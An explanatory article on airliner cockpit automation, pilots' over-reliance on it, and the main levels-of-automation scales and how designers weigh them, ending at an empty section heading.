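# Levels of automation and pilots' over-reliance on automated systems

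## What do pilots do in an automated cockpit?

Cockpit automation steers, navigates and monitors an airliner and controls its engine power without continuous input from the crew. *Safety behaviours* (2019), a training booklet from the Australian aviation regulator CASA, defines automation similarly and describes how pilots have changed from active controllers to increasingly passive monitors. Engineers call this role supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when needed. They rank how much of a task the machine does on levels-of-automation scales, which run from fully manual to fully automatic.

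Researchers and accident investigators have long worried about over-reliance, a side effect of automation in which pilots depend on it more than its performance in the situation warrants. The danger is greatest when one sensor or function has failed and the rest keep working, because most of what the pilot sees still looks normal.

### Systems and sensors

An airliner's automation comes in layers, several of which the crew can switch on or off separately. The lowest layer consists of the flight-control computers. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick or column sends electrical signals to these computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers also provide flight envelope protection, which blocks or resists commands that would take the aircraft past limits such as its stalling angle. They keep working when the pilot flies by hand, so "manual" flight in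 a modern airliner still involves a good deal of automation.

The autopilot moves the controls to hold a heading, an altitude, a rate of descent or a path. The flight director computes the same guidance but only displays it, usually as bars on a screen that the pilot follows by hand. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, adjusts engine thrust. The flight management system (FMS) is a computer that stores the route, the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds. It uses them to calculate a path and target speeds for the autopilot and autothrottle to follow.

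Alerting systems show pilots faults on a central display, which Airbus calls ECAM and Boeing calls EICAS. Separate equipment warns of terrain and other aircraft. *Cockpit Automation*, an entry in the online aviation-safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, says the fault displays have improved pilots' understanding of their aircraft, but that in a complex failure the messages can overwhelm a crew and distract them from flying.

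All these layers depend on a small set of sensors.

| Sensor | What it measures | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Pitot tubes | Pressure of the oncoming air | Airspeed, in combination with static pressure |
| Static ports | Pressure of the surrounding air | Altitude, vertical speed, airspeed |
| Angle-of-attack vanes | Angle at which the air meets the aircraft | Stall warning, envelope protection |
| Radio altimeter | Height above the surface directly below, from a reflected radio signal | Automatic landing, ground-proximity warnings |
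| Inertial units | Acceleration and rotation | Pitch and bank, heading, estimated position |
| Satellite navigation | Position and speed over the ground | Navigation, terrain warnings |

Airliners carry two or three copies of most of these systems. But several layers of automation may use the same sensor, so one bad reading can disrupt more than one layer at once.

### One descent, step by step

A mode is one of the states an automatic system can be in, each with its own targets and behaviour. Pilots read the active modes from the flight mode annunciator, a strip of short labels on the main flight display. The online glossary *Flight Mode Annunciator* shows a Boeing-style layout with three columns, for autothrottle, roll and pitch. The labels matter because the same control can do different jobs in different modes, as it does during an ordinary Airbus descent.

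During the cruise, the pilots enter the expected winds and the approach they plan to fly, and the flight management system (FMS) calculates where the descent should begin. *Control your Speed… During Descent, Approach and Landing* (2017), an article in Airbus's safety magazine *Safety First*, explains that the FMS assumes the aircraft will be steady at its approach speed 1,000 feet above the runway, then works back through every speed and altitude restriction to find that point. The pilots should check their entries against the chart and the forecast, because if they enter the wrong wind, the FMS will calculate a precise path for the wrong conditions.

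At the top of descent, one pilot dials a lower altitude into the control panel and presses the altitude knob. This is one way to engage the managed descent mode, DES, according to *Managed Modes*, documentation from the FlyByWire flight-simulator project. The pilots should then confirm that the selected altitude is the one air traffic control gave them, that the display shows DES, and that the nose drops and the engines go to idle. According to SKYbrary, many training programmes teach this routine as CAMI: confirm the selection, activate it, monitor the result, and intervene if it is wrong.

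In the idle part of a DES descent, thrust stays at idle and the autopilot uses pitch to keep the aircraft on the calculated path, so neither holds the speed exactly. Safety First gives the normal tolerance as 20 knots either side of the target speed. If the speed falls to the bottom of this range, the autothrust adds power. If it reaches the top, the aircraft leaves the path to stop the speed rising further. A stronger tailwind than forecast can push the speed that high. The pilot then gets a message to add drag and has to extend the speedbrakes, which are panels on the wings. The pilot therefore needs to watch the airspeed and the vertical deviation, which is the distance above or below the path.

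The mode display can mislead pilots during a managed descent. *Mode Behavior*, which annotates a pilot's account of the managed descent, notes that the thrust label reads IDLE. In most aeroplanes, an idle descent means that pitch is controlling speed, but in DES pitch controls the path, and the pilot has to remember the difference. Behaviour also varies within the Airbus family. On the A350 and some A330s, the 20-knot band does not apply below about 10,000 feet, where the aircraft stays on the path and the crew must manage the speed.

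Suppose a controller turns the aircraft off its planned route to make room for other traffic. DES works only while the aircraft follows the FMS route, so the pilot needs another mode. In open descent (OP DES), thrust stays at idle and pitch holds the target speed, without following the calculated path. Selecting a higher speed steepens the descent. In vertical speed mode (V/S), pitch holds the selected rate of descent and thrust controls the speed, so if the descent is too steep, the aircraft accelerates even with the engines at idle. The pilots should check the new mode labels and then the distance they have left. A circle on the navigation display marks the distance the aircraft needs to descend and slow to approach speed. If the airport is inside the circle, the aircraft is too high or too fast, and the crew must add drag or fly a longer route.

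Nearer the runway, the target speed decreases in steps as the pilots extend the flaps and landing gear. They do this themselves, checking the limit speed for each setting. They should reach approach speed with the aircraft in landing configuration by 1,000 feet. Safety First names excess energy on final approach as a major cause of runway overruns, so a small lapse in managing speed early in the descent can matter several minutes later.

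ACT ARC, a committee that advises the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on airline training, concluded from incident reports, cockpit observations and flight data that pilots lack understanding and awareness of what the mode display shows. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular without the force of law, treats the pilot flying as always in control of the aircraft, whether the automatic systems are on or off. The other pilot monitors and stands ready to intervene. Both should know the current and desired flightpath at all times and be fully capable of flying it by hand.

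### Over-reliance and its neighbours

Trust is a pilot's expectation that a system will do its job, while reliance is the act of leaving the job to it. The two often go together, but a pilot may doubt an autothrottle and leave it on because the airline's rules require it, or trust it and still check the airspeed every few seconds. Over-reliance, like reliance, is something the pilot does, and whether an action counts as over-reliance depends on the circumstances. Leaving the speed to the autothrottle is reasonable when the equipment is working properly but becomes over-reliance when a sensor that feeds it has failed.

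Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, and so missing failures or noticing them late. According to SKYbrary, pilots who always fly with the autothrottle engaged can quickly stop scanning their speed, and then fail to notice even a large deviation after the autothrottle disconnects. Under this definition, a pilot who checks a very reliable system only occasionally is not necessarily complacent. Calling a pilot complacent requires some standard for how much checking would have been enough.

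Pilots show automation bias when they use an automated aid's output instead of looking for information themselves. This leads to omission errors, as when a pilot assumes nothing is wrong because there is no alert and misses a developing problem. It also leads to commission errors, as when a pilot follows flight-director bars that the other instruments contradict.

Situation awareness means knowing what the aircraft and its systems are doing, what that means and what will happen next. Before the message appeared in the descent above, a pilot with good situation awareness would have expected the tailwind to increase the speed. A person who is out of the loop has been watching rather than acting and is slow to understand the situation and take over. This can happen without misplaced trust, because even a sceptical pilot who is monitoring attentively can need time to work out what the controls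 have been doing.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of why this role is hard, predates the fly-by-wire airliner and deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks people are unreliable will automate whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. Automation has removed the easy parts of the work, and the hard parts that remain now come up rarely.

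Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, especially the sense of how far and when to move a control. An operator out of practice may overcorrect and make the process oscillate, and then be unable to tell whether the fault or their own handling is the cause. The operator also needs knowledge, which is harder to recall when seldom used, and an up-to-date understanding of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build up that understanding, but someone who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time. Because something has usually already gone wrong by then, the person at the controls should be more skilled and less busy than average, but is likely to be less skilled and busier.

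Monitoring is no easier, because vigilance research had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can alert them to problems, but someone still has to notice when an alarm has failed. If designers installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, that person also cannot check its decisions as they happen. An automatic controller can even hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, as an autopilot can when it keeps correcting for ice on the wings. Bainbridge's rule was that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

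In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested that operators take manual control for part of every shift or, if that isn't possible, practise in a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

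The paper's argument draws on other people's studies, some of which complicate it. In one, manual control was better when there was a single variable to manage, but control was better with an autopilot in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply in aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. That helps in an emergency, provided the autopilot still works. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) has since applied the idea of irony, meaning a solution that worsens the problem it was meant to solve, to the discipline's reliance on training, procedures and design as well as automation.

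### The safety record

Airline flying nevertheless became much safer as automation spread. In July 2026, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, reported 2.2 accidents and 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures for 2025. There were 85 accidents in about 38 million scheduled flights by aeroplanes over 5,700 kg. Four were fatal, killing 387 people, 260 of them in one accident. A single year is a poor guide to the trend because the overall rate fluctuates. It was 1.87 in 2023 and 2.56 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025). Other bodies use different criteria for what they count. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, put the 2025 rate at 1.32 accidents per million flights.

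The link with cockpit technology is clearest in Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), which sorts jets into four generations. Jets with glass cockpits (electronic displays) and flight management systems, in service from 1980, averaged 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights over the ten years to 2025. The fly-by-wire generation, in service from 1988, averaged 0.04. Comparing the two over the same years removes some of the effect of better regulation and training, which Airbus also credits, but not differences in the age of the aircraft or in who flies them and where. Airbus also has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of the fly-by-wire generation's flights in 2025. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) places dramatic improvements in the fatal accident rate in the first decade of the jet age, before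 either of these generations entered service.

Airbus attributes much of the later improvement in safety to particular devices. Fatal collisions with terrain fell by 87% between the second generation of aircraft and the third, which added better navigation displays and terrain warnings. Fatal losses of control fell by 91% between the third generation and the fourth, which added envelope protection. Terrain warnings and envelope protection also work when a pilot is flying by hand, so the drop in accidents is weak evidence about what happens when a crew leaves the flying to the autopilot.

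## How are levels of automation defined?

Researchers traditionally treated each task as belonging to either a person or a machine. A scale of levels also includes the arrangements in between. One of the main scales applies to a single decision and another to the pilot's whole way of working, so the same aircraft can rank differently on each.

### Ten levels from undersea robotics

Most later work starts from a scale developed for underwater vehicles rather than aircraft. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed ways for people to control these vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors, from a distance. A vehicle without a cable usually communicates by sound, which travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second. An operator on a ship 1,500 metres above the vehicle therefore waits at least two seconds to see the effect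 of moving an arm. One remedy is to give the vehicle's computer a short goal, such as gripping an object, and let it work out the movements.

Sheridan and Verplank thought nobody yet knew how to build a fully autonomous robot for one-off undersea jobs. They favoured adding modest computer aid while people kept at least the higher-level planning and decisions. That left a wide range of arrangements, which they divided into ten levels.

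| Level | What the person and the computer do |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to the point of handing the chosen action to the computer to carry out. |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options. |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person can ignore. |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it. |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. |
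| 6 | The computer selects an action and announces it early enough for the person to stop it. |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did. |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports what it did only if the person asks. |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and determines whether to report it. |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to report it. |

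The levels apply to one decision at a time, so a single flight involves several of them. In the Airbus descent described earlier, the flight management system calculates where to start descending, and the aircraft descends once the pilot presses the altitude knob. This is roughly level 5. If the speed gets too high, the pilot gets a message to add drag and decides whether to extend the speedbrakes, as at level 4. If the speed falls to the bottom of its range, the autothrust adds power without approval and the crew can see the change on the engine display, which is close to level 7.

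Up to level 7, each step gives the computer more control over the action. From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same work and only its reporting changes. Reporting matters when a pilot has to notice a fault. If the autopilot in Bainbridge's icing example showed only on request how much it was compensating, the pilot would have to think to ask.

The table of levels in Sheridan and Verplank's report is much longer than the version textbooks usually reprint, which gives each level one line. For every level, the original table divides the decision into steps: requesting options, finding them, selecting one, approving it, starting the action and reporting the result. It assigns each step to the person or the computer.

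*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the best-known short version of the 1978 table, but some of the levels differ. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help in the short version, whereas in the 1978 table it carries out the action the person chose. At level 3, the computer narrows the options to a few in the short version but suggests one in the 1978 table. "Level 3 automation" in a paper can therefore mean either arrangement, depending on which table the paper uses.

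### A continuum for pilots

*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a technical memorandum from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the pilot's job as a whole on a continuum from control to management. At the control end, the pilot flies the aircraft directly. At the management end, the pilot directs the systems that fly it.

The continuum rests on Billings's definition of automation as "a process that controls a function or task without human intervention", which other researchers widely accepted. Before that, according to MITRE, a US research organisation, researchers had complained that every definition depended on the system its author had in mind. Under Billings's definition, a single function is either automatic or it isn't. But a pilot can hand over some of an aircraft's many functions and keep others, so there are many positions between an aircraft with no automation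 and one that flies itself. MITRE notes that Wiener had already described a continuum of this kind in 1987.

| Position on the continuum | What the automation does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct manual control | Gives the normal warnings and alerts | Flies by hand from basic instrument readings and makes decisions unaided |
| Assisted manual control | Computes guidance and displays it, for example through the flight director | Flies by hand using that guidance |
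| Shared control | Modifies or limits the pilot's commands and predicts the flight path | Steers through the control computers |
| Management by delegation | Flies the aircraft with the autopilot and autothrottle | Sets heading, altitude and speed, or has the autopilot follow a stored route |
| Management by consent | Controls the flight automatically and prompts the pilot before changes | Must agree to each significant change |
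| Management by exception | Runs the flight almost on its own and announces what it intends to do | Watches and intervenes if necessary |
| Autonomous operation | Runs the flight without normally informing the pilot | Has little or no part, and may be unable to switch the system off |

The continuum makes finer distinctions than "manual" and "automatic" flight. A pilot who hand-flies a fly-by-wire airliner with envelope protection is at shared control, two steps above the bottom. If the pilot then engages the autopilot and dials in a heading, the level changes to management by delegation. Pilots move up and down the continuum during a flight and can be at two levels at once, for example when they steer by hand while the autothrottle manages speed.

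Management by consent and management by exception correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 of the undersea scale. Under either arrangement, an attentive pilot knows what the system is about to do and can prevent it. They differ when the pilot is distracted, because a system that needs consent waits for the pilot to respond, while one that needs only the absence of an objection goes ahead with the change. Management by exception saves work during a busy approach, but a pilot who has stopped checking the system can miss a wrong action.

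### Four functions in ten combinations

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) looked for intermediate levels of automation that would keep an operator involved enough to avoid falling out of the loop. They divided a control task into four functions and asked who performs each one. The functions are monitoring the state of the system, generating possible actions, selecting one of them, and implementing it.

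| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Machine |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Machine |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Machine |
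| 7. Rigid system | Both | Machine | Person | Machine |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Machine | Machine |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| 10. Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

At the batch processing level, the person decides what to do and hands the job to the machine, as a driver does by setting a speed on cruise control. In blended decision making, the machine proposes a choice and carries it out if the person agrees, but the person can instead pick another option or think of a new one. In a rigid system, the person can choose only from the machine's list. In automated decision making, the machine chooses, though the person can add to the list. "Supervisory control", which has a broader meaning in the rest of human-factors research, here means that the machine generates options, selects one and carries it out while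 the person watches and intervenes if necessary. At full automation, the machine does all of this and the person cannot intervene.

The undersea scale had also separated finding options from choosing one, but Endsley and Kaber added monitoring as a separate function and let the person and the machine share a function. They left out how much the machine tells the person afterwards, which accounts for most of the difference between levels 7 and 10 of the undersea scale. Their taxonomy was general enough to apply to an airliner. In a March 2000 report to NASA, a research team matched the levels to the automatic flight systems of the three-engined MD-11 and set out which tasks the pilot and the flight management computer would perform at each level.

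The levels in the table are not as strictly ordered as their numbers imply. In moving from batch processing to shared control, the machine starts helping to generate options, but the person takes back some of the implementation. The person no longer helps generate options when blended decision making gives way to a rigid system, but again makes the whole selection. To say which level in either pair is more automated, someone has to judge which function matters more.

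### Four stages, each with its own level

In the 2000 paper that popularised the short table, Parasuraman and colleagues avoided part of this problem by no longer using a single scale. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Their model divides work into four stages, based on a simple account of how people process information. Each stage can have a low or high level of automation, regardless of the level at the others. An earlier form of the idea came from 1998 research on air traffic control.

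Information acquisition is the gathering of raw data. At a low level of automation, a machine might point a radar or camera to scan an area. At a higher level, it sorts the incoming data, for example by highlighting the items most likely to matter. At an even higher level, it filters the data and shows the person only part of it.

Information analysis turns data into an assessment of the situation. At a low level of automation, a display projects a trend a few minutes ahead. At a higher level, the system combines several measurements into one value, which saves the person from combining them mentally but makes the individual measurements easier to overlook.

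Decision selection is the choice of what to do. The ten levels fit this stage most naturally because they were originally about options, suggestions and approval. A system moves from analysis to decision selection when it goes beyond predicting and makes a recommendation. For example, a system that only estimates the fuel left on arrival is doing analysis. If it also recommends a different airport, someone has had to program how it weighs fuel against delay, weather and other considerations.

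Action implementation means carrying out the chosen action, and its level of automation depends on how much of the physical work the machine does in place of the person's hands or voice. Parasuraman and colleagues used the example of a photocopier. Once a person has decided what to copy, they can sort the copies by hand or have the machine sort, collate and staple them.

### A collision-avoidance system, stage by stage

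Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system as a last defence in case air traffic control and the crew both fail to keep two aircraft apart. The most common version, TCAS II, automates each stage to a different extent.

At the acquisition stage, TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. A transponder is a radio that replies with information about the aircraft carrying it. TCAS uses the time the reply takes to calculate the other aircraft's distance, and a directional antenna to find its bearing. The reply contains the altitude. The crew see the results as symbols on a screen. TCAS does nearly all of this work, but the crew still need to look outside, because an aircraft without a working transponder doesn't appear.

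At the analysis stage, TCAS ranks traffic by urgency, based mainly on the time left until each aircraft is closest to its own. It estimates this time by dividing the distance between the two by their closing speed. If they are 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, or a fifth of a nautical mile per second, that leaves 30 seconds. TCAS also compares their altitudes and vertical speeds, because aircraft that will pass well above or below each other are not a threat. When an aircraft becomes a threat, its symbol changes shape and colour and the crew hear a warning, usually 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point, depending on altitude.

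If the threat persists, the system moves on to decision selection, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. TCAS works out how much vertical separation a climb and a descent would each produce, and chooses between them. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two systems exchange messages so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Each crew hears a single command and sees the range of vertical speeds to fly.

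This is level 4 on the undersea scale, because the computer selects an action and the person may or may not perform it. Operating rules give pilots less choice than that suggests. They must follow the command, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The level describes only the equipment, and rules can remove choices that the equipment allows.

The action stage depends on the aircraft. Without an automatic avoidance function, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the climb by hand. Airbus offers such a function on several aircraft types. If the autopilot is on when the command comes, it follows the required vertical speed while the pilots watch, and they can disconnect it at any time.

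On a single scale, the Airbus function looks like a jump from level 4 to about level 7. The four-stage model shows that sensing, threat assessment and the choice of manoeuvre are the same with or without the function, and that the only change is that the autopilot flies the manoeuvre instead of the pilot. If the other aircraft's transponder reports the wrong altitude, both versions of the system therefore choose a manoeuvre from the same wrong figure. An aircraft with the function follows the resulting command unless a pilot intervenes, whereas one without it follows the command only if a pilot acts.

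### Degree of automation

Giving every system four levels, one for each stage, makes it harder to say which of two systems is more automated. Researchers need such a ranking to test the effects of more automation, such as whether it makes failures harder to handle. Wickens, one of the three researchers who proposed the four-stage model, later worked with other colleagues to combine levels and stages into what they called the degree of automation.

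The ordering is based on three postulates, illustrated here with a hypothetical scale from 0 (no automation) to 3 for each stage. A system's levels are listed in the order acquisition, analysis, decision, action.

1. **A higher level at one stage, with the others unchanged, is a higher degree.** A system at (2, 2, 1, 0) is more automated than one at (2, 1, 1, 0).
2. **The same level at a later stage is a higher degree.** A system at (0, 0, 2, 0), which only helps choose an action, is more automated than one at (0, 2, 0, 0), which only helps analyse the situation.
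3. **Automating a further stage, while keeping the automation already there, is a higher degree.** A system at (2, 2, 1, 0) is more automated than one at (2, 2, 0, 0).

The third postulate follows from the first if "no automation" counts as the lowest level. It is still useful to state because engineers often add a function to an existing system, such as a recommendation to a display. The second postulate is more contentious because it requires a way to decide that a level of analysis and a level of decision-making are "the same". There is no common unit for comparing a display that combines five measurements with one that recommends a single action.

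Many pairs of systems fall outside all three postulates. For example, two systems might help a crew who are short of fuel and may have to land elsewhere. Both collect the same data at level 2, and both leave the flying to the crew.

The first system, Fuel Forecast, combines fuel flow, winds and expected delays to predict how much fuel will remain on landing at each airport. Its analysis is highly automated, but it doesn't suggest where to go, so its decision stage isn't automated at all. Its levels are (2, 3, 0, 0).

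The second system, Airport Finder, shows a simple trend of the fuel remaining and lists airports within range that have long enough runways. The crew must work out for themselves how much fuel they would land with at each. The list gives them some help with the decision, which puts the system at (2, 1, 1, 0).

Fuel Forecast has the higher level at the analysis stage, but Airport Finder reaches a later stage. The first postulate doesn't apply because the two systems differ at more than one stage, and the second doesn't apply because their levels are unequal. The third doesn't apply because Airport Finder doesn't keep all of Fuel Forecast's analysis.

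Adding up the numbers doesn't settle which system is more automated, because the result depends on how each stage is weighted, and the postulates don't include weights. If all stages count equally, Fuel Forecast scores 5 and Airport Finder 4. If a point at the decision stage counts double, both score 5, and if it counts triple, Airport Finder scores higher, by 6 to 5. Without weights, the systems form what mathematicians call a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. For example, a third system with Fuel Forecast's analysis and Airport Finder's list, at (2, 3, 1, 0), would rank above both.

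Experiments on the effects of the degree of automation are therefore easiest to interpret when one system adds to another or differs from it at a single stage. A study that compares systems like Fuel Forecast and Airport Finder may show which design worked better, but it cannot show the effect of "more" automation. This is one of several difficulties behind a dispute over whether to keep the scales.

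### How the road-vehicle scale differs

The most widely known levels of automation are the six for cars. They come from J3016, a standard that the engineering body SAE International first issued in January 2014. The edition in force, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), is dated 20 September and replaces the labels in the 2021 edition with new short descriptions.

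| Level | Label in the 2021 edition | Description in the 2026 edition, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | No driving automation |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Support with steering or speed; the driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Support with both steering and speed; the driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed |
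| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Automated driving under defined conditions; a person must drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Automated driving under defined conditions, with no need for a person to drive in order to reduce risk |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Automated driving under all conditions in which people can drive, with no need for a person to do so |

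SAE International says it changed the descriptions to make the differences between levels easier to understand, but warns that the descriptions are not the definitions. The definitions depend on two ideas. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international counterpart of the previous edition, explains both in detail.

The dynamic driving task covers everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing where or when to travel. At Level 2, the system handles steering and speed but detects and responds to only some of what happens on the road. From Level 3 up, it performs the whole task within the conditions its designers specify, such as slow traffic on a motorway.

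The other idea is fallback, meaning what happens when the system fails or reaches the limit of those conditions. A person or the system must then keep driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal-risk state, such as parked on the shoulder with its hazard lights on. At Level 3, the system can ask a person to take over and must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after asking. Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves when the shoulder is clear. ISO/SAE still classes them as Level 3 because they cannot guarantee a safe outcome everywhere they operate. A Level 4 system must manage the fallback without help, and its designers may prevent the user from taking over.

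J3016 therefore ranks systems by responsibility, while the four-stage model separates kinds of work. J3016 does not cover airliners, but if it were applied to one, every autopilot mode in the descent described earlier would resemble Level 2, because the FAA's guidance treats the pilot flying as always in control. The four-stage model distinguishes the managed descent, in which a computer calculates the path, from vertical speed mode, in which the pilot chooses the rate of descent.

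J3016 also omits types of equipment that are very important in aviation. It excludes systems that only warn the driver or that intervene briefly, such as automatic emergency braking, because neither changes who is driving. By the same reasoning, an aircraft collision-avoidance system would have no level, even though it does nearly all the work of finding traffic and assessing the threat.

The levels apply to whichever feature is engaged, so a car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 0 on the next. They describe the role the design assigns to the person, regardless of what the person does. SAE International gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. If the driver stops watching the road, he or she still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The level stays the same when someone over-relies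 on the system, so it cannot be used to measure over-reliance.

At Level 3, a person who isn't supervising the system must respond to an alert or an evident malfunction. A sensor that gradually loses accuracy may produce neither. The person then has no cue to take over, and safety depends on the system detecting its own fault. At Level 2, as in an airliner, the person is supposed to monitor the system and catch such a fault.

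## How are the scales used in design, airline policy and certification?

A level on a scale describes how a person and a machine share a task, but not how well, so design engineers need a way to choose among the levels. Airlines have used levels to tell crews how to operate equipment already in the cockpit, and European regulators are starting to use them to set how much evidence an applicant must produce before an AI system can be used in flight.

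### Choosing a level during design

Parasuraman and colleagues intended their four-stage model as a design procedure. The designer first decides which stages of a task to automate and picks a provisional level for each. The designer then predicts how these choices will affect users, particularly their mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. If the predicted effects are acceptable, the designer evaluates the level against a second set of criteria, including the reliability of the automation, the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and how easily the new function fits in with other systems. If a level fails, the designer changes it and repeats the evaluation.

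In the managed descent described earlier, when the aircraft is too fast, the pilot gets a message to add drag and extends the speedbrakes by hand. An engineer who wanted to automate this step could leave the first two stages unchanged, because the aircraft's computers already measure the speed and work out that it is too high. The engineer would only need to automate the decision to use the speedbrakes and the act of moving them. On the undersea scale, the system could extend the speedbrakes once the pilot approves (level 5), extend them unless the pilot objects (level 6), or extend them and report it afterwards (level 7).

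The engineer considers level 7 first. It removes a task from a busy part of the flight, although this reduces workload only slightly if the pilot just had to read a message and pull a lever. Situation awareness suffers if the pilot doesn't notice that the speedbrakes are out. After the system has corrected the aircraft's speed on hundreds of descents, the pilot may check the speed less often. The pilot also gets less practice at judging when to add drag, and will need that skill when the system is out of service.

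These objections might lead the engineer to choose level 6, and the second set of tests might lead to an even lower level. If the system's airspeed reading is falsely high, the system will add drag to an aircraft that is already slow, which could bring it close to a stall. At level 5, the pilot has a chance to compare the airspeed with other instruments before the speedbrakes move. The engineer then has to repeat the first four tests for level 5. Complacency may be a problem again, this time because pilots who approve the same request hundreds of times may start approving it without looking.

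Designers who follow this procedure all use the same list of criteria, but the list includes no rule for weighing, for example, a lighter workload against poorer awareness. Two engineers could therefore follow the same steps and choose different levels of automation.

### Weighing the gain against the cost of failure

A calculation can make some of these trade-offs explicit. The simplest version compares averages over many uses. Automation that works correctly brings a gain, G. It fails with probability p, and a failure costs C on average. Automating is worthwhile if

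(1 − p) × G > p × C

The cost of a failure depends partly on the pilot. If r is the chance that the pilot notices the failure and recovers in time, then

C = r × (cost of a failure the pilot catches) + (1 − r) × (cost of a failure the pilot misses)

The numbers in this example of automatic speedbrakes are invented. One unit is the saving from one descent in which the speedbrakes work properly, so G is 1. The speedbrakes fail on one descent in 100,000. The loss from a failure is 100 units if the pilot catches it and 1,000,000 if the pilot misses it.

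| Chance that the pilot catches the failure | Average cost of a failure | Expected cost per descent | Expected gain per descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50,095 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 100,090 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 200,080 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The equipment is equally reliable in every row. Automating has a net benefit if pilots catch 95% of failures, roughly breaks even at 90% and does net harm at 80%. Almost all of the harm comes from the failures that pilots miss, so a modest drop in the share they catch can outweigh the entire routine benefit.

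The chance that pilots catch a failure may also depend on the level the engineer chooses. Suppose the level 5 version saves 0.6 units per descent, because the pilot still has to approve each extension, but pilots catch 98% of its failures. Its expected loss is 0.20, so its net gain is 0.40. The level 7 version is better if pilots catch 95% of its failures, with a net gain of 0.50, and worse if they catch 90%, with a net gain of about zero. An engineer who compared the two versions only when they were working would always choose level 7.

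Better equipment doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. If the engineer halves the failure rate to one in 200,000, but pilots respond by checking less and catch 90% of failures instead of 95%, the expected cost stays at 0.50. Experiments are needed to test whether pilots behave this way.

Sheridan and Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000) applies the same kind of reasoning to the narrower question of whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Either can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm. The method combines each one's rates of these errors with the likelihood of a failure, the harm from wrong decisions and the benefits of right ones.

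For example, suppose an airspeed reading goes wrong on one flight in 10,000. Relative to a correct decision, a missed fault carries a penalty of 100,000 units and a false alarm a penalty of 10. The pilot misses 10% of faults and raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 flights without a fault. An automatic monitor misses 1% of faults but raises a false alarm on one in 100 flights without a fault. The average penalty per flight is about 1.00 unit for the pilot and 0.20 for the monitor, so the monitor is the better choice.

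If a false alarm does 100 units of harm instead, perhaps because it makes crews abandon an approach, the monitor's errors do 1.10 units of harm per flight and the pilot's do 1.01, so the pilot is slightly better. The harm assigned to a false alarm has a large effect on the result because real faults are so rare that the monitor raises about a hundred false alarms for each one it detects.

These calculations are only as reliable as their inputs. Engineers can estimate how often a familiar component fails, but nobody can give a probability for the unforeseen faults that worried Bainbridge. The catch rate is also uncertain until pilots have had time to get used to the system. And an average treats one disaster as equal to many small losses, which passengers and regulators may not accept.

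### Moving between levels in flight

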